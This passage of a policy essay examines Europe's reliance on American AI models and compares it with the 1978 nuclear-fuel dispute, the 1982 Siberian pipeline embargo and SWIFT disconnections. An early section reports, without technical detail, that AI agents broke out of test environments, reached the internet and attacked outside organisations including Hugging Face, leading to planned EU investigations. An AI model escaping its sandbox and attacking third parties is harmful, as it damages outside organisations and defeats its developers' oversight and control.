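Joint purchasing may be the more useful idea. The Lyon firm has to accept Anthropic's standard terms, while a buyer acting for several governments could ask for a notice period and for access to an older model if officials block the newest. Anthropic could promise to apply for a licence, but not to disobey an order from BIS.

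### The planned investigations

The Commission's first serious use of its powers is likely to be over a different problem, AI models attacking outside organisations during tests. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

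Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Virkkunen told an audience in Dublin on 14 October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could be delayed until January. Officials had asked whether the hacks affected any organisation based in the EU. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

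The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act exempts research. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, notes that legal experts doubted in October whether the Act covered the incidents, because both happened during tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also think the current rules exclude research and testing. Regnier disagrees, saying the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a company loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

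Regnier's reading explains the question about EU victims. If an escaped agent breaks into a French company's servers, the company suffers the same harm whether or not the model was on sale. The AI companies can answer that legislators chose to exempt research, and that the exemption would be worth little if it ended whenever research went wrong. Sources told Bloomberg that the Commission might instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

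The AI Office has few people to run these cases. Virkkunen put its staff at more than 140 in June, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, while the news agency AFP put the total at about 125 in October. OpenAI or Anthropic could assign more engineers than that to a single model.

### Whether enforcement could cost Europe access

A company that fears fines or intrusive inspections might release its models later in Europe, or not at all. This objection is strongest for a model like Mythos, whose maker has few European users to lose. An inspection could also require the company to hand over the model's parameters, its most valuable secret and what a foreign intelligence service would most like to steal. The company could avoid that demand by keeping a restricted model out of Europe.

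The objection is weaker for ordinary Claude or ChatGPT subscriptions, because a company that left Europe would lose revenue and customers to competitors. According to the Commission, most of the relevant companies have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models and are carrying it out. The worst delays of 2026 also had little to do with European law. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from foreigners in Britain, which has no AI Act, as well as in the EU.

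American officials could react even if the companies did not. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg noted that the investigations could escalate tensions with Washington. If the Commission fined Anthropic heavily in the spring, Washington could treat the fine as a trade dispute and be less inclined to give ENISA access to the next model. The Commission has already agreed to cut back parts of the Act, though it cited competitiveness as the reason.

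Dropping enforcement would not remove this risk. In June the Commerce Department shut out users in countries that had no dispute with it over AI law, and European governments had no enforcement decisions to trade away because their enforcement powers had not yet taken effect. The Commission might do better to keep the safety investigations separate from talks about access, since a fine that officials offered to reduce in return for Mythos would look like the protectionism Trump complains about.

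### European and Chinese substitutes

The EU's other source of leverage is reducing its reliance on American models. In June 2026 the Commission presented a package of measures to do this, including a preference for European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI. The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reports that Virkkunen used the order against Anthropic to urge the package's "swift adoption". The European Parliament and the member states must approve the measures before they become law.

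The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would expand the EU's data-centre capacity and its autonomy in cloud services and AI. Its definition of frontier AI includes models that "approach" the state of the art, so a European model could qualify for support even if it trailed the American ones. The European Commission also wants European developers to use its AI Factories, which are publicly supported computing centres, and the larger "gigafactories" it plans to add. The Commission suggests in a press release that a planned equity fund could also attract private investment.

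More computing capacity would help European users only if they had a good enough model to run on it. The obvious European supplier is Mistral, the French company whose chief executive argued for independence at Evian. Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that BNP Paribas, one of France's largest banks, expanded its partnership with Mistral while it was waiting for Mythos. The bank wanted to prepare for AI models that can attack banks. The Lyon firm could send its contracts to a Mistral model on French servers, and neither the model's maker nor the host would be American.

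The best open-weight models are Chinese, including Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Once the Lyon firm has downloaded such a model, neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can switch off its copy. Moonshot could still stop publishing new versions, and the firm would have to trust a model whose training it cannot inspect. Under the action plan, Europe is meant to use open models for cyber defence while avoiding "new strategic dependencies", but moving from Claude to Kimi might well create one.

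These models trail the leading American ones by some months. How much that matters depends on the work. To find out for contract checking, the firm could run last year's contracts through Claude and Kimi K3 and compare the mistakes. If Kimi K3 misses a few more unusual clauses, a lawyer can probably catch them during a short interruption in access to Claude.

In cybersecurity, a small lag can matter much more. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in April that frontier models' cyber capabilities were doubling every four months. If that pace continued, a model eight months behind would have about a quarter of the leader's capability. A bank that defends itself with a weaker model may miss flaws that an attacker with a stronger one can find.

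The substitutes also run on imported hardware. Most advanced AI chips are American designs subject to BIS export controls, and the EU would need a great many to fill its gigafactories. However, a ban on new chips would take effect more slowly than a loss of access to US-hosted AI, because installed chips would keep working.

### The cost of autonomy

According to the action plan, building frontier models in Europe would take "urgent, large scale equity investment". Jacob Helberg, the American official behind Pax Silica, thinks that countries pursuing digital sovereignty waste money on duplicate systems. A ministry required to choose a European supplier might use a weaker assistant every working day to protect itself against a rare loss of access. The order of June 2026 lasted eighteen days and left Anthropic's older models available, so Claude Opus 4.8 would have been a sensible fallback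 for most offices.

Some users, however, face longer interruptions. American sanctions on the International Criminal Court's officials have no end date, and a sanctioned organisation would lose the older American models along with the new ones. The June package limits its preference for European companies to the most sensitive contracts, where this argument is strongest. A hospital or a court could also keep an open-weight model in reserve fairly cheaply, because its developer has already paid for the training, but would need computing power and staff who had practised switching over.

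Matching the American companies would cost far more than building a model some months behind theirs, but it might give the EU the kind of bargaining power that Britain gained from its own nuclear technology in the 1950s. The weaker model would not provide that power, because Washington would have little to gain by sharing.

Even a weaker substitute for Claude would make the Commission's threats to use its market powers more credible. If the Commission ordered Anthropic to withdraw Claude from Europe today, Anthropic would lose sales, but thousands of European firms would also lose a tool they use, so Anthropic can reasonably doubt that the Commission would do it. The Commission could make the threat more easily if the Lyon firm already used Mistral or Kimi K3 alongside Claude.

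## Nuclear fuel in 1978 and the Siberian gas pipeline in 1982

Western Europe has built a substitute for an American technology before. In the 1960s its power companies came to rely on uranium enriched by the US government, and by the 1990s they could manage without it. In between, Washington changed the terms for its allies twice, for nuclear fuel in 1978 and for gas-pipeline equipment in 1982. European governments achieved much more in those disputes than over Claude in June 2026, mainly because much of the fuel and equipment was already in Europe.

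### Why European reactors needed American fuel

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily in a reactor. The light-water reactor, an American design that most of Western Europe adopted, needs fuel with roughly 3 to 5%. Raising the percentage is called enrichment and takes very large plants. Until the 1970s, the US government supplied nearly all the enrichment that Western power companies bought. A West German company that ordered a light-water reactor therefore committed itself to American fuel for the life of the reactor, unless another supplier built an enrichment plant.

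Two agreements from 1958 and 1960 governed nuclear trade between the United States and the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), through which EU countries cooperate on civil nuclear power. The European Commission's *Commission Communication to the Council Concerning the Conclusion of an Agreement* (1995) credited American materials, equipment and technology with bringing Europe's nuclear industry to maturity.

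Supply became less certain in 1974, when the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped taking new enrichment orders because it had sold all the capacity it expected to have. That year, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research, and Congress began to consider stricter terms for every customer.

Europe already had two enrichment projects under way. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had signed a treaty in 1970 to enrich uranium in centrifuges through a joint company, Urenco. France founded Eurodif in 1973 with partners including Belgium, Italy and Spain, and its plant at Tricastin started up in 1979. So neither the American halt to new enrichment orders in 1974 nor the law of 1978 can explain why the companies began. France wanted an independent nuclear industry anyway, and its partners hoped to make money. American conduct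 probably helped the companies mainly by sending them customers. A power company that could not get an American contract could sign with Eurodif, Urenco or the Soviet Union, which also sold enrichment.

### What Congress added in 1978

The new export terms became law on 10 March 1978. The restriction on reprocessing in the U.S. Congress' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* (1978) troubled Euratom most. Reprocessing plants dissolve used fuel and separate out the plutonium, which can be used in reactors or bombs. Under the Act, foreign buyers could get American fuel only if they agreed not to reprocess it or pass it on to another country without US approval.

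The existing agreements with Euratom gave the United States no such right over reprocessing. Congress left them in force but changed what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses fuel exports, had to establish before issuing a licence. Without a concession, Euratom would have received no fuel under those agreements.

As a concession, Congress let shipments continue for thirty days, and for another 23 months if Euratom agreed to negotiate. After that, the President could extend the exemption by a year at a time if he determined that ending cooperation would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or endanger US security.

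Under the Act's licensing procedure, the commission must publish and explain its decision if it can't approve an export. The President can then authorise the export himself after giving Congress sixty days to object. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for Congress (Kerr and Nikitin 2026), describes this power as still available. An applicant whose case is delayed gets written reasons. A foreign power company therefore has no vote in the decision but can read why its fuel has not come, whereas Anthropic's customers had no such explanation to read in June 2026.

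Congress paired the new conditions with a promise of reliable supply. It told the President to propose a stockpile of enriched uranium for countries whose supply failed. The stockpile would hold up to 100,000 megawatt-years' worth, enough to run a hundred large reactors for a year. Congress also wanted an international fuel authority. To benefit, countries without nuclear weapons would have had to give up building new enrichment and reprocessing plants. The authority was never created. West Germany and the Netherlands, which were investing in Urenco, would have had little reason to accept the bargain.

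### Yearly waivers and a new agreement

Euratom responded to the Act by entering prolonged talks. Carter (1980), in *Exports of Nuclear Fuels*, told Congress that Euratom had accepted "discussions" in July 1978, on the understanding that these would exclude matters still under review in an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. The two sides met in November 1978 and September 1979 and planned a third meeting for April 1980, after the study ended. The exemption would have expired in March 1980, so Carter extended it for a year. He argued that continued cooperation was essential to showing that the United States was a reliable partner in energy supply.

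His successors did the same every year until 1995. The order published by the Reagan Library (1983) was the fourth. European plants went on reprocessing under the old terms, while their right to new American fuel depended each spring on a finding by the US President. Euratom had no part in that decision, though it had met the only condition within its control by agreeing to negotiate.

The yearly waivers could not extend the 1960 agreement, which expired on 31 December 1995. With no agreement in force, trade in US-obligated material would have stopped. An American obligation follows nuclear material after delivery, so a lapse would also have affected plutonium from American fuel that a Japanese company had sent to France for reprocessing. According to the European Commission, the EU held an average of 341 tonnes of plutonium in 1994, of which about 31% carried American obligations. The Commission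 estimated that Europe could lose up to 10 billion ECU (the currency unit that preceded the euro) of business if the lapse lasted many years, and thought the United States might lose a similar amount.

In early 1994 the Commission asked Warren Christopher, the US secretary of state, to exempt the new agreement from the 1978 conditions. He refused in June but promised flexibility. An exemption would have been hard to get through Congress. Kerr and Nikitin explain that an ordinary agreement takes effect unless Congress passes a law blocking it, while an exempted one needs a law approving it.

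After fifteen formal negotiating sessions, the two sides compromised. Euratom accepted that the United States had a right to consent to reprocessing, and the United States consented in advance to reprocessing at a list of European plants for as long as the agreement lasted. EU ministers were still dissatisfied in July 1995 and sent the Commission back to Washington over outstanding issues, according to Parltrack's *Euratom/USA agreement for peaceful nuclear cooperation* (1996). The parties signed that November, after talks that CORDIS's *Signature of EURATOM-USA agreement for peaceful nuclear cooperation* calls "lengthy and difficult".

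The *Agreement for cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (1996), printed in the Official Journal of the European Communities, gives Europe representation in the strict sense, which it lacked in 1978 and the Lyon firm lacks now. Before either side suspends or ends cooperation, it must consult the other and consider the need for "security and continuity of supply and adequate time for replacement". It may act only if the other side then fails to correct the problem. A joint committee meets to deal with problems. If the United States demands its material back, it must pay the market price. Three arbitrators can settle a dispute if both sides agree to use them, and some questions about what survives the agreement's end go to arbitration automatically.

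The Commission had also worried that Congress might change the law again. The agreement can't prevent that, but it allows the EU to suspend its side if the United States blocks the agreed trade.

The two sides described the advance consent differently to the bodies that had to approve the deal. The Commission told EU ministers that it was irrevocable in practice. President Clinton (1995), in *Message to the Congress Transmitting the EURATOM-United States Nuclear Energy Cooperation Agreement*, told Congress that the United States could suspend it if the plants no longer met criteria in US law. The agreement allows suspension only in serious cases, such as a threat to the safeguards or physical protection at a plant, so the Commission's description was closer to how the consent would work in practice.

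Europe's own enrichment plants partly explain the result. By 1995 the Commission had described the EU as "no longer dependent on the U.S. in the nuclear sector", and Clinton hoped the agreement would show that the United States meant to be a reliable trading partner. The United States was by then competing for customers. It still had some leverage through the obligations on a third of Europe's plutonium, which may be why Euratom conceded the principle of consent. The agreement's initial thirty-year term ended in 2026, and it continues for five years at a time unless one side gives six months' notice.

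William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, expects something similar with AI. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he argues that overly strict controls push buyers towards other suppliers and lead other countries to develop alternatives, even inferior ones. His examples include satellites, encryption and night-vision equipment. With enrichment, getting from the Urenco treaty to the 1995 agreement took about 25 years.

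### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Congress's planned stockpile eventually took a much smaller form, under international rather than American control. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for a fuel bank belonging to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. Governments had to contribute another $100 million. According to the Arms Control Association (2015), the EU, Kuwait, Norway, the United Arab Emirates and the United States had pledged that much by May 2009, and the agency's board approved the bank in December 2010.

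The bank has held its full stock since 2019. The 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium are stored in 60 cylinders at a metal plant in the east Kazakh city of Oskemen. Вологодская (2026), in *Безопасность, не вызывающая сомнений*, reports that this is enough to load one standard 1,000-megawatt reactor. The IAEA says it could power a large city for three years. The Diplomat (2019) put the cost at $150 million, which was meant to cover twenty years of operation. Russia owns a similar reserve at Angarsk.

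A country can draw on the bank only if it meets five conditions, which the IAEA lists:

- exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of enriched uranium to a nuclear power plant;
- the country can't get the uranium on the market, from another government or in any other way;
- the agency's latest inspection report found that the country had not diverted any declared nuclear material;
- the agency's board is not considering any problem with inspections there;
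- the country has an agreement that opens all its nuclear material to inspection.

The agency's Director General decides whether a request qualifies and keeps the board informed. The board does not vote on individual requests, which makes it harder for a large member state to block one. The requesting country pays the full cost of restocking and may use the uranium only as fuel for power reactors. It can't enrich the uranium further, reprocess it or resell it unless the agency agrees.

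None of the conditions concerns the country's relations with the United States. If Washington stopped supplying a country for political reasons, and other suppliers followed, the country could still qualify as long as its inspection record was clean. It could also qualify if it was building its own enrichment plant, since the IAEA maintains that the bank does not affect any member's right to build one. Congress had made giving up that right a condition of its own scheme.

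When The Astana Times published *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, no country had requested fuel from the bank. It is hard to tell why. The market may work well enough that nobody needs it, or governments may feel that one reactor load isn't worth much. The bank might also discourage cutoffs just by existing, because a supplier gains less from cutting off a customer who can get fuel from the bank in Oskemen.

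### The embargo on the gas pipeline

The second dispute began with martial law in Poland in December 1981. President Reagan held the Soviet Union partly responsible and stopped American companies from supplying it with equipment for transporting oil and gas. He was targeting a 5,700 km pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe, and European companies were making much of its equipment. John Brown Engineering in Scotland, for instance, was building turbines around rotors designed by the American company General Electric.

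The December rule left a gap, because the French company Alsthom-Atlantique had a licence to make the same rotors. Commerce Department specialists thought the controls would have to be extended if they were to block or delay the pipeline, according to the CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions*, a paper from the time. They proposed applying the controls to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign products based on American technology. Reagan did both in June 1982.

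According to the European Community (1982), the EU's forerunner, the new rules covered any company in the world that Americans owned or controlled, even if its products contained nothing American. They also covered a foreign company using American technical data if an American licensor still received royalties, or if the company had promised in its licence to follow US export rules. This applied no matter when the data had left the United States, so a French factory that had bought a design years earlier could now need permission from Washington to ship products made from it to Russia.

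The Commerce Department invited comments until 21 August, two months after the rules came out, and the Community delivered its own on 12 August. It argued that a state may regulate people and goods on its own territory and its own nationals abroad, and that a company incorporated in France is French whoever owns it. It added that machines and designs have no nationality. It complained that the United States had acted "without sufficient consultation" and was breaking contracts that had been lawful when the companies signed them. Earlier American embargoes, including the one on grain for the Soviet Union, had let companies honour existing contracts.

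The Community also thought the embargo would fail, because the Soviet Union could finish the line with its own turbines and its existing pipelines had enough spare capacity for the first deliveries in 1984. Meanwhile, European companies would learn that an American licence could suddenly lose its value. Hardt (1982), a paper for Congress, reports that the head of the US Chamber of Commerce also questioned unexpected new foreign-policy controls in a July letter to the White House, while still supporting tight controls on militarily important technology.

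### Orders to deliver

Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 allowed ministers to forbid British companies to obey foreign trade restrictions. In August 1982 the government used it to tell four companies, including John Brown, not to comply with the embargo. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver compressors it had already built, and a Soviet ship collected them at Le Havre.

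These orders meant that the companies could not obey one government without disobeying the other. But the orders also helped the companies. John Brown, for example, wanted to deliver and could now tell Washington that British law left it no choice.

Washington punished the companies that delivered equipment for the pipeline, but less and less severely. It first cut off Dresser France from all American goods and technology. Officials were preparing a milder penalty for John Brown as workers in Scotland loaded the equipment onto a Soviet freighter, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soft line on U.K. firm urged* (3 September, in the New Zealand archive Papers Past). The article cites a New York Times report that Secretary of State George Shultz and Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige had telephoned Reagan to suggest barring the company only from American oil and gas products.

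In September 1982, a court in The Hague also ruled against the embargo. A French buyer had ordered seismic sensors for the Soviet Union from Sensor, a Dutch company with an American parent, and Sensor had cited the embargo as its reason for not delivering. The judge held that the American rule had no proper basis in international law and ordered Sensor to deliver.

Reagan lifted the controls on 13 November 1982. He announced that the allies had agreed to study their energy needs, tighten controls on strategic goods and coordinate their lending to the Soviet Union, though France promptly denied being party to any such agreement. The administration had long wanted limits on lending, and Hardt's paper, from three weeks earlier, describes officials hoping that the dispute over equipment would strengthen their case. The announcement therefore let Reagan claim something in return for ending an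 embargo that the allies were openly defying and American exporters disliked. Siberian gas reached Western Europe in 1984, as the Community had predicted.

In 1985, Congress responded to the complaint about broken contracts by restricting the President's power to interrupt existing contracts through foreign-policy export controls. The restriction did not cover national-security controls, and national security was the reason the Commerce Department gave for its letter to Anthropic.

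### Cylinders, compressors and hosted models

Operators typically refuel a light-water reactor every year or two, and they can store fuel for the next round. If American deliveries had stopped in March 1978, a power company in Hamburg could have kept generating electricity while it looked for another supplier. Even a sudden ban, without the generous two-year grace period, would have left time to negotiate. A customer in Lyon had no comparable reserve when Anthropic switched off Fable 5.

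The closest AI equivalent to a stored cylinder of enriched uranium is an open-weight model on the firm's own machines. The model has the advantage that using it does not use it up. But enriched uranium from Kazakhstan works as well in a reactor as uranium from Ohio, whereas an open-weight model is different from, and usually weaker than, the model the firm has lost access to. Creating an AI version of the fuel bank would first require persuading a company to deposit its best model.

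Washington has also held back the most sensitive part of both technologies. The 1995 agreement covered reactors and fuel but not the transfer of sensitive nuclear technology, which includes know-how for enrichment and reprocessing plants. The Economist leader reprinted in The Straits Times predicts a similar hierarchy in AI, in which the United States keeps the best capabilities, allies may get the next best, and the rest of the world buys a deliberately limited version. Selling a model's answers over a network while keeping its parameters at home already resembles selling fuel without the enrichment plant.

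The pipeline orders worked because the compressors were in a French factory, and French workers could load them without help from Texas. If the French government had ordered a company to keep Claude running in June 2026, Anthropic or an American cloud provider could still have ended the service from the United States, whatever their staff in France did.

A European company that held a licensed model's parameters on its own machines would be much more like Alsthom with its rotors. Its government could order it to keep the model running, and Washington could punish the company by refusing it the next version or the next shipment of chips. American makers of closed models have good reason not to grant such licences, because a thief needs to copy the parameters only once.

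The Community's legal argument does not transfer well either. In 1982 it objected that the United States was regulating European companies in Europe, but it accepted that a state has authority over its own companies, and the letter of June 2026 bound an American company. Allied governments could object that the order was unreasonable or that nobody had consulted them, but their strongest argument from the pipeline dispute would apply only if Washington tried to control a European company running its own model.

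## SWIFT, a payment-messaging network owned by its users

The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT, now written Swift) is a European company that owns and runs a network carrying payment instructions between banks, many of which own shares in the company. In 2018 Washington put pressure on the company over this network. Iranian and Russian banks lost their access even though they were members.

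### What a payment message does

If the Lyon firm owes a supplier in Mumbai €50,000, its bank takes the money from the firm's account and sends the supplier's bank a Swift message with the amount and the supplier's details. If the French bank keeps an account at the Indian one, the Indian bank moves €50,000 from that account to the supplier's. Otherwise, the payment goes through a correspondent bank where both have accounts, and that bank also gets a message. The money moves only as entries in the banks' books. Swift holds no funds and manages no accounts. It has more than 12,500 users in over 200 countries and territories.

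A bank that Swift disconnects keeps its money and its accounts abroad but loses the standard way to send other banks instructions about them. Its staff can phone or email instead, but the receiving bank then has to verify each instruction by hand and type it into systems designed to read Swift messages. Many banks won't do that for a small customer, especially one that a government has just put on a sanctions list. Exporters who doubt that they will be paid stop shipping. In a 2022 statement quoted by ABA Banking Journal (2022), the White House predicted that removal from Swift would harm Russian banks' "ability to operate globally".

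### Shares, board seats and central banks

Swift is a cooperative under Belgian law, with about 2,400 shareholders according to its *Position Specification*, a recruitment document for a board post. Under its by-laws (Swift, 2024), a bank's shares are proportional to what it pays for the network each year, and the board reallocates them at least every three years. A bank entitled to five or more shares must become a shareholder.

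Until October 2026, countries obtained board seats by the same measure. According to Swift's governance page, the six countries with the most shares could each propose two directors, and the next ten could each propose one. The other countries had to form groups to compete for the last three of the 25 seats. Russian banks chose their first director in 2015, according to WatersTechnology's *Russia Nominates Astanin To Swift Board*.

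Under the by-laws, the board can suspend or expel a shareholder for breaking the rules, or because regulations affect its shareholding, and must give its reasons in writing. A shareholder that is no longer an active user is presumed to have given up its shares. A bank that Swift has to disconnect may therefore lose its vote too, so the vote does little to protect its access to the service.

The central banks of the G10, a group of large advanced economies, have also jointly overseen Swift since 1998, led by the National Bank of Belgium. According to Swift's page on oversight, they see board papers, security audits and incident reports. A wider forum shares their findings with other central banks, and the page lists Russia's among them. The overseers' main tool was "moral suasion", meaning they could recommend but not order.

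A Belgian law now makes the requirements enforceable and gives the National Bank more power to demand information (Goret and de Guzman, 2025, in *The 2025 Financial and Market Infrastructures and Payment Services Report*). The text adopted in committee, the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (2025), applies its strictest duties to providers that handle at least a billion financial messages a year.

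The law also required Swift to split its board in two. The supervisory board, which has 15 members, four of them independent, first met on 6 October 2026. The profiles in Swift's *Supervisory Board* (2026) show that three of the other eleven members come from American banks, including the chair, who is from J.P. Morgan. British and French banks supply two each, and Canada, Japan, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates have one each. The Emirati member is the only one from the Middle East or Africa, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE Banks Federation nominee Ahmed Abdelaal joins Swift Supervisory Board* (2026).

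A new 25-member council lets shareholders and users advise the company. For many countries, this replaces a vote on the board with consultation, although their banks still vote at the annual meeting. The *Position Specification* describes the aim as separating the role of representing shareholders and customers from that of supervising the company.

### Iran in 2012

On 15 March 2012 EU governments agreed to forbid messaging companies to serve the Iranian banks on the EU's sanctions list, and the ban took effect two days later. Swift called disconnection an "extraordinary and unprecedented step" but said the decision forced it to act because it is incorporated in Belgium.

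American pressure contributed. The month before, a US Senate committee had approved a bill that threatened Swift itself with sanctions, and Congress passed a version of the threat that August.

The Iranian banks' shares in Swift gave them no hearing before the EU acted, but European law let them go to court afterwards. Bank Mellat, one of the largest, persuaded the EU's General Court in January 2013 that the Council had not justified putting it on the sanctions list. The Council appealed, which kept the bank on the list, and lost in February 2016. By then the nuclear agreement with Iran had lifted the sanctions on the bank, and Swift was reconnecting Iranian banks.

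### Iran in 2018

President Trump withdrew from that agreement in May 2018 and announced that American sanctions on Iranian banks would return in November. The EU wanted to preserve the agreement, so in August it extended its 1996 blocking statute to forbid European companies from complying with the renewed sanctions. Britain had used much the same method over the gas pipeline in 1982.

In 2014, when the European Parliament and others were urging Swift to disconnect Russia and Israel, Swift said it would not cut off institutions because of political pressure. It said that it had "no authority to make sanctions decisions" and followed European law, according to Finextra's *Swift bemoans pressure to cut off Russia and Israel from network*.

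In November 2018, Swift suspended some Iranian banks on the day American sanctions returned. No European law required it to do so, and the blocking statute discouraged it. In a short statement, Swift called the step regrettable and said it was taken for the stability of the global financial system. It did not mention the sanctions, perhaps because the blocking statute forbade Swift to comply with them.

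US Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin had warned three days earlier that Swift could face sanctions if it kept serving the listed banks. Swift was vulnerable because it had a data centre in Virginia, American customers and American directors. Some American politicians and campaigners also wanted to punish the banks whose employees sat on Swift's board.

Those banks had more to lose than Swift did. Much of world trade is priced in dollars, and a bank generally needs an account with a bank in the United States to make dollar payments for its customers. In 2014 BNP Paribas had agreed to pay almost $9 billion for breaking American sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and it lost the right to clear some of its dollar payments through New York for a year. Many of Swift's directors would have endangered their own employers by voting to keep the Iranian banks.

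User ownership therefore worked against Iran, because the banks that owned Swift needed dollars and very few of them needed Iranian business. Many European banks had already chosen to stop handling Iranian payments, so few of them wanted the messages that Swift would no longer carry.

Britain's orders of 1982 had worked because a compressor was beyond Washington's reach once it was on a Soviet ship. The blocking statute failed because a Swift message to a bank in Frankfurt is useless if the bank is afraid to act on it. No European government is known to have taken action against Swift for its decision. Doing so would have exposed the company to punishment from both sides.

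France, Germany and Britain tried to build a substitute instead. Their company, INSTEX, was meant to let European importers of Iranian goods pay European exporters to Iran, so that no payment had to move between Europe and Iran. It completed one known transaction, for medical goods, in 2020. Its owners closed it in 2023.

### Russia in 2022

The EU used its own sanctions powers again after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Swift (2022) attributes the decision to disconnect Russian entities to the EU, in consultation with Britain, Canada and the United States. A regulation of 1 March named seven entities, and Swift disconnected them and their designated Russian subsidiaries on 12 March. Those eleven days let other banks finish or reroute payments, and were much more notice than Anthropic's customers had in June 2026.

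Russia had won a seat on Swift's board seven years earlier, and its central bank had a place in the oversight forum, but neither affected the regulation that Swift was bound to follow. European dependence on Russian energy gave Russian banks much better protection. The EU left Gazprombank and Sberbank off its first list of banks to disconnect, largely because European companies used them to pay for gas and oil, and it did not disconnect Sberbank until June.

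In 2012 and 2022, Swift followed orders from the EU, which makes law for its home country, Belgium. In 2018 it went against EU policy because the US government could do its owners more harm. The owners did not vote on any of the three decisions.

### The agreement on payment data

Europe did better in a dispute over who could read the messages. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain payment records from Swift's American data centre, which held copies of European messages too. American newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006.

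The G10 central banks, which oversee Swift, learned of the subpoenas in 2002 and concluded that the matter lay outside their job. Three days after the story broke, the National Bank of Belgium's *Oversight of SWIFT* (2006) stressed that the central banks were concerned with financial stability. Their role as overseers had given them the information, but their mandate did not cover privacy, and the public did not learn of the subpoenas for four years.

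Swift then added a data centre in Switzerland, so that from the start of 2010 messages within Europe no longer needed a copy in the United States. The US Treasury had been able to get these records with a subpoena while they were kept in Virginia, but now it needed Europe's cooperation.

EU governments signed an interim agreement on 30 November 2009 to keep the data flowing. The next day the Lisbon Treaty came into force and gave the European Parliament a veto over agreements of this kind. The Parliament vetoed the agreement on 11 February 2010, by 378 votes to 196, because members thought its privacy protections were too weak. American officials, who had been dealing with governments, now had to win over legislators, and Vice-President Joe Biden addressed the Parliament in May.

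The Parliament approved a revised agreement in July by 484 votes to 109. It differed from the first in several ways:

- Europol, the EU's police agency, has to confirm that each American request is specific enough before Swift may send anything.
- An EU official posted to Washington can examine the Treasury's searches and block those without a link to terrorism.
- Europeans have clearer routes for asking about their data and having errors corrected.
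- The two sides foresaw a possible European system that would do the searching in Europe and send only the results.

These safeguards looked weaker in practice. Europol's data-protection inspectors reported in 2011 that the American requests were nearly identical and too general to check properly, yet Europol had approved them all. The Treasury gave some of its reasons orally and allowed no notes. The Commission later decided against building a European system. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013, the Parliament called for suspending the agreement but could not do so alone, and the Commission declined.

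Still, the Parliament had stopped a practice that Washington cared about and obtained better terms within five months. It had a legal right to refuse, and the data was in Europe. Farrell and Newman distinguish between gathering information from a hub and cutting others off from it, which helps to explain why Europe did better here than in 2018. The Treasury needed someone in Europe to hand over the records, but it could frighten banks away from Iran without European help.

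### What a seat at an AI company would give

If Anthropic had had Swift's old structure, French customers could together have proposed a director. That director would probably have learned of the Commerce Department's order on 12 June 2026 a few hours before the Lyon firm did, while officials were pressing Anthropic to withdraw its models. The board would have faced the same threat of criminal penalties as the management. Like Microsoft's European board, it could have asked for legal advice and objected.

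The director could do more about decisions the company makes itself. Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing, sets its list of supported countries and decides how much notice its contracts promise. A board with European and Indian members might well have admitted a bank from Frankfurt or Mumbai to the project in April, as long as the White House did not object. But a customer-owned Anthropic would still buy American chips and rent American data centres, so US officials could put pressure on its suppliers.

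No leading American AI developer gives its users shares in proportion to their use or reserves board seats for them. Singapore's sovereign fund GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority have invested in Anthropic, and Japan's SoftBank is among OpenAI's largest investors, but none of the three announced a right to appoint a director when it invested.

The AI companies' governance leaves little room for user control like SWIFT's. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose a majority of its board. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. Google's parent, Alphabet, is publicly traded, so anyone abroad can buy voting shares, but its two founders hold special shares that give them about half the votes.

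American law gives foreign investors who want a quick deal good reason to settle for a passive stake. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, can review even a small foreign stake in a company that develops critical technology or holds sensitive data on many Americans, if the stake comes with a board seat, an observer's seat or access to technical secrets.

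Such a stake does not seem to bring early warning either. MGX, an investment company backed by the Emirati state, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, yet in July 2026 the Emirati government was asking Washington to include its partners in the process.

The closest thing to Swift's model is ASML's stake in the French AI company Mistral. In September 2025 ASML, a Dutch machine maker, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and agreed to use Mistral's models in its products and operations. It received about 11% of the shares and a seat on the committee that advises Mistral on strategy, which gives a foreign customer a formal advisory role at its supplier. A small bank gets Swift shares in proportion to its modest messaging bill, but the Lyon firm has no comparable way to get a stake in Mistral.

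## Satellite navigation and internet names

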